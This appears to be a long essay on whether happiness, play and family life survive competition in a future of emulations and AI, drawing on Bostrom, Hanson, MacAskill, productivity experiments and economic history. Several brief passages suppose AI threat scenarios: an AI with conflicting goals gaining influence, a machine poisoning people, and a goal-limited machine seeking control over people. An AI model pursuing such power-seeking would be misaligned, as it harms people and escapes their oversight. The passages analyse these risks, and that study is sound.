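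Christiano (2019) draws a much looser assumption from this in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. If an AI whose goals conflict with ours has a good plan for gaining influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources, and with AIs that do what they want, should be able to follow a matching plan. They would acquire money, knowledge and control over machines, and could decide later how to use them for their own ends. If people who care about family life began with 90% of all resources, they could expect to keep about 90% of the influence.

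Competition between people and machines is not symmetrical, though. A machine might release a poison that kills people, but people could not poison a machine. An AI that does what its users want may also repeat their mistakes, and some people may hand their resources to an AI with different aims because doing so seemed wise at the time. Christiano treats the claim as an assumption and looks for ways it could fail.

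The argument also applies only to what people want for the long term. Those who spend heavily on themselves now will lose influence to those who save, whether the savers are machines or other people. If most of the value of family life lies in people having it now, with the children they have, then 90% of the influence over the distant future does little to make up for giving it up.

### Taxes, subsidies and a power to enforce them

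Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat the resources they reach will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. One group can try to be patient alone, but if people coordinate, they might not need to race so hard.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a free market would protect play and family life against very productive rivals. The argument for relying on the market is that people who value these things can spend their own money on them, and that governments do not normally tax investment to make sure that people have fun.

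One risk is that agents that care only about growth could become powerful enough to rob the others, either openly or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. The others could rob them too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Even perfect enforcement of existing property rights would leave unclaimed stars to whoever reached them first.

Values can also drift. People who love puppies may change their minds, or have children who prefer to reinvest everything. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" as a partial remedy. Before altering its own mind, an emulation could make a copy of itself and give the copy the power to reverse the change within a set time if the copy thought the change was for the worse.

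Free riding is also a problem. Suppose a million people would each give up some money to ensure that happy families exist in the distant future. Each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and that everyone gets the same result whether or not they paid. So they all spend the money on something else, and the families disappear, although everyone would have preferred that they all pay and the families survive.

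Bostrom considers a ban on the most dangerous ways of living, such as outsourcing one's whole mind to specialist modules. He thinks a ban would be wasteful, because outsourcing may be the most efficient way to do many jobs. A tax on outsourcing, with a subsidy for minds that keep consciousness and enjoyment, would let people use it where it brought the largest gains. Preventing growth-maximising agents from appearing would be harder. It might take a completely static society, where nobody could experiment or improve themselves, and Bostrom regards such a "fossilized world" as undesirable in itself.

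A tax could stop the puppy lovers from falling behind. Their wealth grew by 4% a year, while the full reinvestors' wealth grew by 5%. Suppose the two groups are equally wealthy, and a government takes a tenth of the reinvestors' returns and gives it to the puppy lovers, who invest it. As long as the tax lasts, both groups' wealth grows by 4.5% a year, and the puppy lovers can keep their puppies without losing ground.

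If a second, equally rich country reinvests everything and nobody there pays the tax, it grows by 5% a year. After somewhat more than 900 years, the country with the puppies holds only 1% of their combined wealth. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton could sustain such a policy. He adds that a government that foresaw the result might abolish the subsidy long before anyone overtook it.

A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could keep the tax. Bostrom allows it many forms, including a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading states, and a widely shared moral code with some means of enforcement. It could leave most of life unregulated. To govern distant colonies, it could build into every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on, and it could delay settlement until it knew how to do this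 reliably. Shulman's probes would need similar technology, so anyone who doubts that an instruction could survive for billions of years should doubt both proposals.

If it worked, a singleton could save things that patience can't. It could prevent the race, and the waste that went with it, by giving out property rights before anyone set off. Hanson is much less troubled by what evolution may do to our values, but he agrees that nobody could take control of evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe" (Hanson 2003).

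### How likely anyone is to restrain competition

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks happened when farming replaced foraging. Such a future could turn out well. He argues that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid one without a world government, strong coordination between many separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

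Assadi finds that the historical evidence on world government is mixed. Over the long term, people have organised themselves into larger and larger groups, from bands of foragers to states and a connected world economy. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world state that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that life on Earth has left. He also considers conquest. By his figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration today might raise a country's share from 15% to about 95%.

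Coordination without a government is possible, at least on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat moved to the next place every day. The fishers watched each other, so they needed no outside authority. On a larger scale, states agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Restraining growth would be harder, since a state that broke such an agreement could gain an advantage over the others.

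Assadi discusses several ways technology might help states keep agreements. States could place large deposits with a third party and lose them if they broke a treaty. Reliable lie detection could let leaders prove their intentions. Rivals might also build machines together to enforce what they had agreed, but they would have to trust the machines. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked legitimate but would accept fake warheads. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon.

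Assadi treats the argument from patience as a case of defensive advantage. Groups could compete hard for a time, then turn to what they valued once they were safe. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will make travel between groups of galaxies impossible, and defence will then be perfect. He is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for such distant benefits.

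He combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't supply numbers. Suppose a world government is 50% likely, strong coordination is 40% likely without one, and a strong defensive advantage is 30% likely without either. The chance that none of the three happens is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. An optimist who gave each of them an 80% chance would get less than 1%. But if states had failed to form a world government, they would probably distrust each other, so it would be odd to remain equally confident that they could coordinate.

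The formula gives a minimum only if competition is certain to take over when all three conditions are absent. Someone who thinks that play and family life put people at little competitive disadvantage, or that people will keep returning to them, can reject that assumption. Assadi also cautions that if competition shapes history more than deliberate decisions do, a deliberate decision to restrain it may not achieve much. He concludes only that it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, which seems correct.

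### A post-growth economy for AI

Some economists want common rules now, without waiting for emulations or space travel. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human well-being. They draw on post-growth economics, a group of approaches that reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They mainly suggest replacing maximising with "satisficing", which means reaching enough of several things at once without pushing any to an extreme. Their guide is Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with a floor of human needs that everyone should be able to meet and a ceiling of environmental limits that the economy should not exceed.

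The policies that O'Neill and colleagues propose include caps on the energy that data centres use, taxes on environmental damage, and limits on computing. Caps matter because greater efficiency often leads people to produce more instead of using less. They would also turn the main AI laboratories into non-profit bodies under collective ownership, or create an international research institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would favour AI that people use as a tool over AI that acts on its own.

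Several of the proposals would protect play and family life directly. Shorter working hours would give people more time at home, and a job guarantee could pay for socially valuable work that markets undervalue. Retired people are cited as evidence that life need not revolve around paid work, since they often turn to their communities, learning and caring for others.

The argument about what such an economy would do to AI is less convincing. O'Neill and colleagues write that developing very capable AI in a growth-driven economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. But a company's products need not have the same goal as the company. A firm that wants higher profits can sell a program designed only to win at chess. O'Neill and colleagues also find it harder to imagine disaster from a machine tasked with giving everyone enough within environmental limits than from one tasked with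 maximising GDP. The ceiling on resource use does make their view more plausible, but such a machine might still seek control over people who threatened to break the limits, because control is useful for almost any goal.

Their proposal is weakest on rivals that keep growing. A country that capped its computing while others did not would be in the same position as the country with the puppy tax. O'Neill and colleagues want to govern AI as a global commons, with many overlapping authorities instead of one central power. This is a version of Assadi's strong coordination, but they explain little about how it would restrain a state that refused to join. They point out that people already know how to tackle climate change but have not done so, because of vested interests and existing economic structures. A cap on AI would face the same obstacles. Their programme is much more detailed than Bostrom's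 about what people could choose if they were free of competition, but it has less to offer on how they could become free of it.

### Rules that nobody can undo

A power strong enough to protect human values worldwide could also suppress them. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent and oppressive global regime, and he leaves open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because its people would have no freer country to compare it with and its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind other countries.

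This is hard to fix, because the lack of outside competitors is also what allows a singleton to subsidise play. At present, a government that treats its people badly may lose them to other countries, or lose a war to a richer one. A singleton would face neither danger, so it could be kind even if that reduced output, but it could equally be cruel. Assadi notes Hanson's suggestion that a world government might also decay for lack of competition, as old legal systems and software tend to do.

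Bostrom describes another route, through binding alliances. If property rights broke down and a general struggle for resources followed, alliances would mix agents who valued play with agents who did not. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had committed themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives. While the outcome was uncertain, each alliance would want more members, so some agents who valued play could demand lasting protection as a condition of joining. Those who had joined the winning side would then be permanently safe.

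He calls this a risky detour in which many would die, some eudaemonic agents would choose the losing side, and a sufficiently destructive weapon could kill everyone. It also depends on commitments that nobody can fake, which will probably be difficult, judging by the disarmament contest. The detour could give eudaemonic agents bargaining power before a singleton existed, but the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, because it would have to make laws for its members and prevent new rivals from arising.

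The philosopher William MacAskill worries about a different kind of permanence: a well-meaning, stable regime could still preserve the wrong values. *Better Futures* (2025) separates the chance that humanity survives this century from how good the future will be if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a future in which we survive would on average be only 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Making survival certain would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. The figures are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views.

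Competition that removed happiness would lead to a poor future, but so would a rule that permanently fixed today's idea of happiness. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing now to a particular vision would be a great mistake. He also argues that lasting path-dependence is likely soon, so early choices could shape the future for a very long time. He aims for what he calls "viatopia", a state of society that can guide itself towards a very good future without knowing in advance what that is. It would probably have little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views and careful ways of making large decisions. The measures he discusses include preventing autocracy after very capable AI arrives, agreeing on rules for space, and making explicitly temporary commitments.

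Shulman's probes could avoid part of this problem. He suggested that they might carry an instruction to obey later orders that travel behind the frontier, instead of a fixed description of a good life. People at home could then go on thinking while the probes raced. But whoever controlled the orders would control most of the reachable universe, which brings back the danger of tyranny.

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that progress is hard to make, so he ranks work on better futures only roughly level with work on survival. Viatopia also has to deal with competitors who don't want to wait. If a temporary agreement to hold back expired before people had settled on anything better, the race could restart, and whoever had prepared for it would have an advantage. A society that wanted time to reflect would therefore need some way to stop its members from racing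 ahead, which means giving someone at least part of the power that makes a singleton dangerous.

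## The case that happiness, play and family survive because they are useful

Patience and common rules are ways of keeping happiness, play and family life even if they slow growth. A more optimistic view is that they slow growth little, if at all, because they also contribute to it. Happy people may work harder, play may teach skills and lead to new ideas, and parents bring up the next generation of workers. Even jokes and poems may help, by showing other people how clever their authors are. If so, agents who gave these things up would grow more slowly, and competition would favour those who kept them.

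### Happiness as motivation

Animals repeat what gives them pleasure, such as eating, and stop what causes them pain. Happiness may also motivate people more generally, making a cheerful worker try harder than a miserable one. Finding that happy workers produce more wouldn't prove this, because success can make people happy and a good manager might make workers both happier and more productive.

Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, dealt with this problem by choosing at random whom to make happier, in experiments with more than 700 people. In one, 276 students at the University of Warwick spent ten minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers and were paid according to how many they got right. Some had first watched ten minutes of comedy, while the others had watched a calm film or nothing. The comedy raised happiness by about one point on a seven-point scale,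 and those who saw it got over 10% more sums right. Sgroi (2015) explains in a briefing of the same name that they attempted more sums but were no more accurate, so the gain came from effort.

In another experiment, 74 students received chocolate, fruit and drinks worth about two dollars each, and did almost 20% better than 74 who received nothing. The snacks might have helped by relieving hunger, but that would not explain the gain from watching a comedy clip. Oswald and colleagues put the average gain from being made happier at about 12%.

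They also studied students who had recently experienced a bereavement or an illness in the family. These students were less happy and less productive, and the effect lasted for about two years. This is weaker evidence about happiness, because researchers can't assign bereavements at random, and grief also takes up time and disturbs sleep. The finding is also a problem for the view that family life survives because it is useful, since a worker with no family would have avoided this loss of productivity.

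*Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2022) tested the link in a real job, which ten minutes of addition does not much resemble. The study followed 1,793 sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres. Every Thursday for six months, the workers received an email asking how happy they had felt that week, and answered by clicking on one of five faces. Bellet and colleagues used the weather to separate the effect of mood on sales from the effect of sales on mood. Gloomy weather made workers less happy, by an amount that depended on how many windows their building had. Because customers rang from all over the country, the weather outside a call centre should not have changed what its callers wanted.

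They estimate that one extra point of happiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, led to about three more sales a week, a rise of 12% on an average of 25. (In a 2020 version of the paper, Bellet and colleagues estimated 18% to 24%, but for a rise of one standard deviation, or nearly one face on the five-face scale.) Happier workers sold more mostly because they turned more of their calls into sales. They did not take fewer breaks or work longer hours. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023), a summary of the study, the gain was close to 20% for complicated work such as renegotiating contracts and negligible for routine orders.

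Elsewhere, good moods have made workers less productive. Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity*, studied 2,720 workers at nine American call centres, using rain and the results of local sports teams to identify changes in mood unrelated to work. When mood improved by one point on a five-point scale, workers took about 0.9 to 1.3 fewer calls an hour, from an average of 7.1, and spent more time unavailable for calls. The estimates are imprecise, and workers reported their mood on only about 15% of the days they worked.

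The loss was largest among workers on fixed pay, who made up most of the sample. A good mood seemed to help those who earned mainly commission. The Warwick students were paid by results, and most of the British Telecom workers received large bonuses, so the findings may be consistent. A cheerful person may work harder when extra effort raises their pay and take longer breaks when it doesn't. The two call-centre studies also measured different things, since a worker who takes fewer calls may still sell more. An employer who could choose workers' moods might want salespeople to be cheerful and complaint handlers to be slightly unhappy.

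All this evidence is about humans as they are now. The experiments compare people in a better mood with similar people in a worse one, and none compares people with a worker that has no moods.

Happiness can be useful and still be scarce. British Telecom's workers chose the saddest of the five faces more often than any other, although the estimate implies that making them happier would have substantially increased broadband sales. Perhaps the company did not know this, or did not know how to make workers happier at a reasonable cost.

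### Play as practice, and families as schools

Young animals chase and wrestle before they have to hunt or fight. Games give children practice in talking, bargaining and following rules, at an age when mistakes do little harm. Adults who tinker for fun sometimes discover things that nobody would have paid them to look for.

Suppose a worker has a method that produces 10 units a day, and hears of another that is equally likely to produce 12 or 6. The new method would produce 9 on average, so he should not try it on his last day before retirement. But he should try it if he has 100 days left. He loses 1 unit on average on the first day, and half the time he then gains 2 units a day for the other 99 days, so on average he ends up 98 units ahead. People rarely do this calculation. They try new things because they are curious or bored, and some of the new things turn out to be better.

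The case for the family is even stronger, as long as workers are human. A child needs many years of feeding, teaching and company before she can do much paid work. Parents provide most of this unpaid, because they love their children, and an economy that had to hire people to do it all would grow more slowly. The argument applies less well to family life beyond bringing up children. A long retirement spent with grandchildren, for example, adds little to anyone's output unless the grandparents help with childcare.

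Copying would greatly reduce the upbringing needed per worker. If an employer made a million copies of one well-brought-up adult, the 20 years spent raising her would come to about ten minutes per copy. An economy of emulations might still need some new children, because skills go out of date and experienced minds may become set in their ways. But it could run with very few children, and so very few parents.

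Kinship might also remain useful as a way to discourage people from copying themselves recklessly. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant suggests that the law should treat a person and all of that person's copies as a single unit, rather like a family, with a fixed number of votes and a duty to support its own members. Other participants ask how units that wanted a comfortable life could defend their resources against more efficient ones, and what would stop a unit from abusing its members. Even if the scheme worked, it would preserve the family mainly as a way of sharing costs.

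### Art and humour as signals

People dance, joke, write poetry and throw parties, much as their ancestors did in the Stone Age. Bostrom discusses the theory that such behaviour is a costly signal, a display that is hard to fake because only those with some hidden quality can manage it. In the standard example, only a fit peacock can carry a large tail, so peahens have evolved to find large tails attractive.

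Suppose an employer will pay 100 extra for a quick-witted worker but can't tell which applicants are quick-witted. Writing a good comic poem takes time and effort worth 40 to a quick-witted applicant and 120 to a slower one. If a good poem earns the extra 100, a quick-witted applicant gains 60 by writing one and a slower applicant would lose 20, so the employer can treat the poem as evidence of quick wit. If future employers needed evidence like this, wit and poetry could survive strong competition.

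Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives several reasons for doubt. The most important is that there may be cheaper evidence. Professional lenders already give more weight to a borrower's bank statements than to an expensive watch. In future, auditing firms might inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. A signal that is costly to fake can still be cheap for an honest person to send. If the audit in the example costs 5, a quick-witted applicant gains 95 by choosing it, compared with 60 by writing poems for employers.

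He also notes that many displays in nature are linked to sexual selection, whereas minds that reproduce by copying don't need to attract a mate. And some costly signals aren't worth preserving. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Even if future minds did put on displays, these might not be beautiful.

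Auditing could fail because an inspector might be dishonest, as the disarmament software was, or because some qualities, such as loyalty under pressure, might be hard to detect by examining a mind at rest. Displays would then still be useful, but competition would favour whichever display gave the most reliable evidence for the least effort. There is no particular reason to expect that display to involve humour.

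### Hanson's hard-working descendants

Hanson argues that workers could have good lives even under extreme competition. In *The Age of Em* he expects emulations to earn little more than the cost of running them, but he doesn't think this would make them miserable. Most people in history have been poor and worked hard, and he argues in the blog post *Poor Folks Do Smile* that a life near subsistence can be well worth living.

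Emulations would also be spared much of what has made poverty unpleasant. According to a comment in *Superintelligence 18*, apparently by Hanson, they would have no pain, hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and their surroundings could look luxurious because virtual scenery costs so little. Another participant objects that workers who ignored the scenery would outcompete those who enjoyed it, and the reply is that a room can be luxurious without being distracting. According to a further comment, people need comfort less than they need something to be enthusiastic about, which work might provide.

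Selection might help preserve happiness. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. Someone who loves her job needs less supervision than someone who hates it, so employers may prefer to copy people who like their work. They would need to choose only a few people from millions of candidates.

However, selection would favour enjoyment only as far as it made people work better, and a dutiful or anxious worker might be just as productive as an enthusiastic one. Employers would also need people who agree to be copied, but people can agree for reasons other than enjoyment. One participant in the discussion expects that some would consent with almost no assurances about what would happen to their copies, for instance because they did not identify with the copies. Hanson's argument therefore shows that a happy workforce is possible, and perhaps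 likely for work that depends on enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that one is guaranteed. The argument is weaker for play and parenting than for happiness, since a worker who enjoys her job all day may have little time for either.

Hanson compares people who reject this future with parents who are thinking of disowning a child. He advises such parents to study the child's life carefully before deciding, because the value they think the child has betrayed may turn out to be an opinion they could revise. Foragers often despised farming life, and farmers often despised industrial life. Hanson thinks people today should likewise find out what their descendants would enjoy and take pride in, and what those descendants would criticise about us. He says he can't confidently call someone wrong who does this and still wants to disown their descendants.

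This is good advice for anyone who objects only that the emulations would work long hours. But it depends on the descendants having experiences, because otherwise there would be no point of view for us to take and nothing to discover about what they enjoyed.

### Whether the most productive mood is a happy one

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) agrees that we should not judge how emulations would feel by imagining ourselves in their place. But he thinks their surroundings would hardly matter, because an employer could use the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery to make a worker cheerful or miserable in any setting. In an unregulated market, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made workers most productive.

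Most people in international surveys say they are quite or very happy, and the average is about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. This might suggest that moderate happiness helps minds like ours to function, but Bostrom finds the inference weak because a mood that helped our ancestors may not help emulations. Cheerfulness might have spread because it advertised good health and good standing in the group. In that case, auditing could make cheerfulness unnecessary, as it could poetry.

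He also suggests that joyful people may be more inclined to creative leaps, which many employers would not want. A sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes might be more productive in most jobs. At worst, working life could be like running up a steep treadmill with no break for the next 49 years, and then death. But if joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive state, an economy of emulations could be close to paradise.

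Bostrom says we do not know which of these is true. The experiments on mood don't settle the question. The British Telecom study gives some support to the cheerful possibility and the American one to the gloomy possibility, but both concern the ordinary ups and downs of office life, not the extremes that an owner of emulations could try. Because so much depends on the answer, Bostrom would want somebody to be able to intervene if things went badly, and workers to have a way out if their lives became worse than not existing.

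### Exploring without enjoying it

The best reply to the optimists is that motivation, exploration and reliable evidence will always be useful, but don't have to involve anything like human experience. Yudkowsky made this argument about novelty in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He agrees that trying new things is useful, but argues that an efficient mind could explore without anything like human boredom. The usefulness of novelty therefore doesn't show that any intelligent mind would eventually tire of doing the same thing, as people sometimes assume.

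An efficient mind in the position of the worker with 100 days left would calculate that a trial was worthwhile, try the new method for one day, and use the better of the two for the other 99. It would not need curiosity to begin, and it would not become restless by the fiftieth day. It would explore again only if it had reason to expect a further improvement. If there were a million identical workers, one could run the trial and tell the others.

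An optimist can reply that the calculation is easy only because the example has two methods. An inventor can't list everything she might try, let alone assign probabilities, so a liking for novelty may be the best substitute for calculating. This is a good reason to expect capable minds to have some general drive to explore, but a weaker reason to expect them to like the same novelties as we do, because a machine could be strongly drawn to new alloys and have no interest in new jokes.

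Yudkowsky's *Value Is Fragile*, also from 2009, argues more broadly that losing even one human value could ruin a future that kept most of the others. If our successors shared nearly everything we care about but could not feel bored, they might identify the single best experience and repeat it indefinitely. Their future would contain enjoyment but no play, and probably nothing we would recognise as growing up.

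The argument also applies to happiness. *Losing the Future*, a 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue chose its moves by estimating its chance of winning, and rebuilding it to use pleasure and pain would not have improved its play. In humans, those feelings belong to an old system for reinforcing behaviour, and evolution added deliberation later. The supplement gives little reason to think that the most efficient possible mind would have the same structure, and offers the best guess that such a mind would not need consciousness either.

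Chess is an easy case, because Deep Blue never had to think about its own thinking. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledges that nobody understands the subject well enough to say whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious. But history gives a reason to expect alternatives to conscious reflection. In the 2000s, some enthusiasts insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, since the brain was the only design known to work, but engineers then found other ways.

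The supplement's guess is that a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people) has a significantly less than 50% chance of caring about consciousness, and a still lower chance of caring about happy experiences. Pleasure seems more likely to reappear than humour, because it could be a crude solution to a problem that many learning minds face. But a machine that valued pleasure might fill galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that could feel it, which would preserve a kind of happiness but no play or family life.

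### Useful, and the best way to be useful

Suppose that an unhappy salesperson makes 25 sales a week, a happier one makes 28, and a machine that feels nothing makes 40. The British Telecom study is evidence only about the difference between the two salespeople. It gives a company a reason to care whether its employees are happy, but no reason to keep employing people instead of using machines.

Something is useful to an agent if the agent does better with it than with nothing in its place. To survive competition through its usefulness alone, it must also do at least as well as every substitute a rival can find, after accounting for the time and resources each requires. Happiness, play and family life are clearly useful in many human settings, so they are not pure waste. Whether they can also match every substitute depends on technologies and kinds of mind that don't exist yet.

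This uncertainty also gives optimists some support, because a better substitute may be impossible or too difficult to find. In human brains, pleasure may be so closely involved in learning that removing it would damage everything else. The first emulations would therefore probably keep their feelings, since engineers could copy a brain long before they understood how to redesign one. That protection would weaken as engineers learned more, and a machine built from scratch might never have it.

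Partial usefulness still helps something survive, because it reduces the cost of keeping it. If keeping puppies had recovered three-quarters of its cost, the puppy lovers' share would have taken about 1,840 years to fall to 1%, instead of 460. The tax needed to stop the fall would have been a quarter as large, though someone would still have had to want the puppies enough to collect it.

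## What past growth has done to leisure, family life and happiness

If competition removes whatever slows growth, we should see some sign of it in history. The two great changes in how people make a living were farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, and industry, which began to transform Britain around 1760. Farming spread even though it seems to have made many people's lives worse. Industrial growth began badly too, but later brought shorter working hours and longer lives.

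### Why farming spread

Farmers could get more food than foragers from the same land. According to Assadi, this let them support larger populations, which tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Few people would have chosen this outcome, but nobody could decide for everyone.

The advantage did not have to be large. If there was one farmer for every hundred foragers, and the number of farmers grew 0.1% a year faster, the two groups would be equal in size after about 4,600 years.

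Much of the evidence that farming made people less healthy comes from skeletons, because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses from several continents, though in some regions height stayed the same or rose. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. They describe stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

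Early European farmers may also have been short because their ancestors were. Farming spread across Europe partly through migration, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that genetically predicted height fell sharply when it arrived. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of genes and living conditions by comparing the heights of 167 ancient Europeans, estimated from their bones, with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic (the period of the first farmers) were 3.8 cm shorter than expected. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. After they also allowed for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which chance would produce 12% of the time.

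The genetic correction is also crude. In a 2021 preprint of the study, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of prehistoric stature variation*, genetic scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in height, and only 24 of the 160 people were foragers.

Signs of disease in bones are even harder to interpret. A frail child who catches an infection may die within days and leave an unmarked skeleton, while a stronger child survives long enough for the illness to mark the bone. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) explains that a healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking skeletons, which archaeologists call the osteological paradox. Adult height has a similar problem, because it can be measured only in people who survived childhood. Early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers in many places, but not everywhere, and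 the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Whether early farming was more productive

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested whether farming gave people more food for less work, which might have led them to accept worse health. He used data on more recent foragers and on farmers who used only hand tools. He counted the time spent processing grain as well as growing it, and allowed for seed and storage losses. Farmers obtained about 1,040 kilocalories per hour of work, and foragers about 1,660. At those rates, feeding three people 2,100 kilocalories each a day would take about six hours of farming or less than four of foraging.

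Bowles also adjusted for risk and delay. A forager who uses many wild species is less exposed to one bad harvest and does not wait months to eat what he has worked for. With these adjustments, farming returned slightly less than 60% as much as foraging.

Recent farmers differ from the first ones, but most of the differences probably make early farming look more productive than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and improved crops, while the foragers in the data mostly live on poorer land than earlier foragers did. A more serious weakness is that the data cover few forager groups, whose returns vary widely. One statistical test gives a very low probability that the difference is due to chance, but another gives nearly 8%. Bowles has good reason to doubt that farming was clearly more productive than foraging, but less support for saying how much less productive it was.

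A forager might still have gained by planting a little, because an hour in the field only had to yield more than his least rewarding hour of foraging, not his average one. But that doesn't explain why anyone would give up the best wild foods to farm full-time. Bowles suggests that settled families could raise more children because they didn't have to carry them from camp to camp, and that farmers armed themselves to protect their stores. Larger, better-armed groups could then take over their neighbours' land.

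Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, argue that farming also needed new rules about property. If custom requires a man to share whatever food he brings home, he has little reason to spend months growing a crop. People invented farming independently perhaps a dozen times at most, which suggests that knowing how to plant seeds was not enough. Bowles and Choi reject the older theory that growing populations forced people to farm, because the first farming in the Middle East followed almost eight centuries of stable or falling population.

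The economic historian Robert Allen puts more weight on technology. In *The Third Check* (2025), he treats domesticated crops, and later the plough, as raising productivity. But when people had more food, fewer of them died and the population grew. Each extra worker on the same land added less food than the one before, until everyone was back at subsistence. Allen also thinks living standards probably fell as agriculture emerged. He and Bowles disagree about how productive farming was, but they agree about how it affected most farmers' living standards.

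The sickness could also have had causes other than poor harvests. Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that early farmers lived close to one another and to their animals, so infections could spread easily.

There is no direct record of how much ancient people played or how happy they were. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less sedentary leisure. It also reports that children in farming societies generally start work earlier than children of foragers. But farmers kept family life and had more children than foragers, which was a large part of their advantage in a world of human farmers. This supports the claim that competition can spread a way of life that is worse for the people living it, but it does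 not show that everything they valued for its own sake will disappear.

### Working hours since industrialisation

Between 1760 and 1840, British output per person rose but real wages hardly did. Economic historians call this period the Engels pause. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, an essay on a future in which machines can do all human work, notes that many people born at the start of this period finished their working lives before the gains reached them. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth also found that the English worked considerably longer hours in 1830 than in 1760, using court records in which witnesses described what they had been doing at the time of a crime.

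The trend then reversed. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns's *The Times They Are Not Changin'* (2007) puts the average working year in 1870 at nearly 3,300 hours in Germany and about 3,100 in the United States. By 2023, according to the OECD, the figures were about 1,340 and 1,800. Part of the fall in Germany reflects the spread of part-time work, and starting in 1870 makes the fall look larger because hours were unusually long then. Even so, if growth always removed leisure, we would expect hours to have risen.

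Adults also work fewer hours in rich countries than in poor ones. *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos, 2018) found averages of about 19 hours a week in rich countries and 29 in poor ones. These averages include people without jobs, and count unpaid work on family farms but not housework. A higher wage means a worker gives up more pay for each hour off, but it also lets them afford more time off. Across countries, the second effect seems to have been stronger. Within the richest countries, however, people on high wages work at least as long as people on low ones.

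Leisure has grown much less than the fall in working hours suggests. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, added up Americans' paid work, housework and schooling since 1900 and found that leisure per person rose by only four or five hours a week, while average income increased about sevenfold. Men did less paid work, but women did more, and young people spent more time at school. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners saved less time than one might expect. Stevenson argues that families at first used them to meet higher standards of cleanliness and cooking, and American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965.

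Industrial growth has therefore left room for leisure, but people have taken most of the gains as goods, education and other things. Some of the leisure they gained depended on law. Britain's Factory Act of 1833, for example, banned factory work for children under nine and limited the hours of older ones.

### Fewer children, more time with each

Women around the world had about five children each in the early 1960s. By 2024 the United Nations put the figure at about 2.3, and in South Korea it was 0.75. If family life means having many children, modern growth has been very bad for it.

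Parents now spend more time with their children. Kim Parker and Wendy Wang of the Pew Research Center found that American mothers increased their time on childcare from 10 hours a week in 1965 to 14 in 2011, and fathers from 2.5 hours to 7. The increase per child was even larger because families had become smaller.

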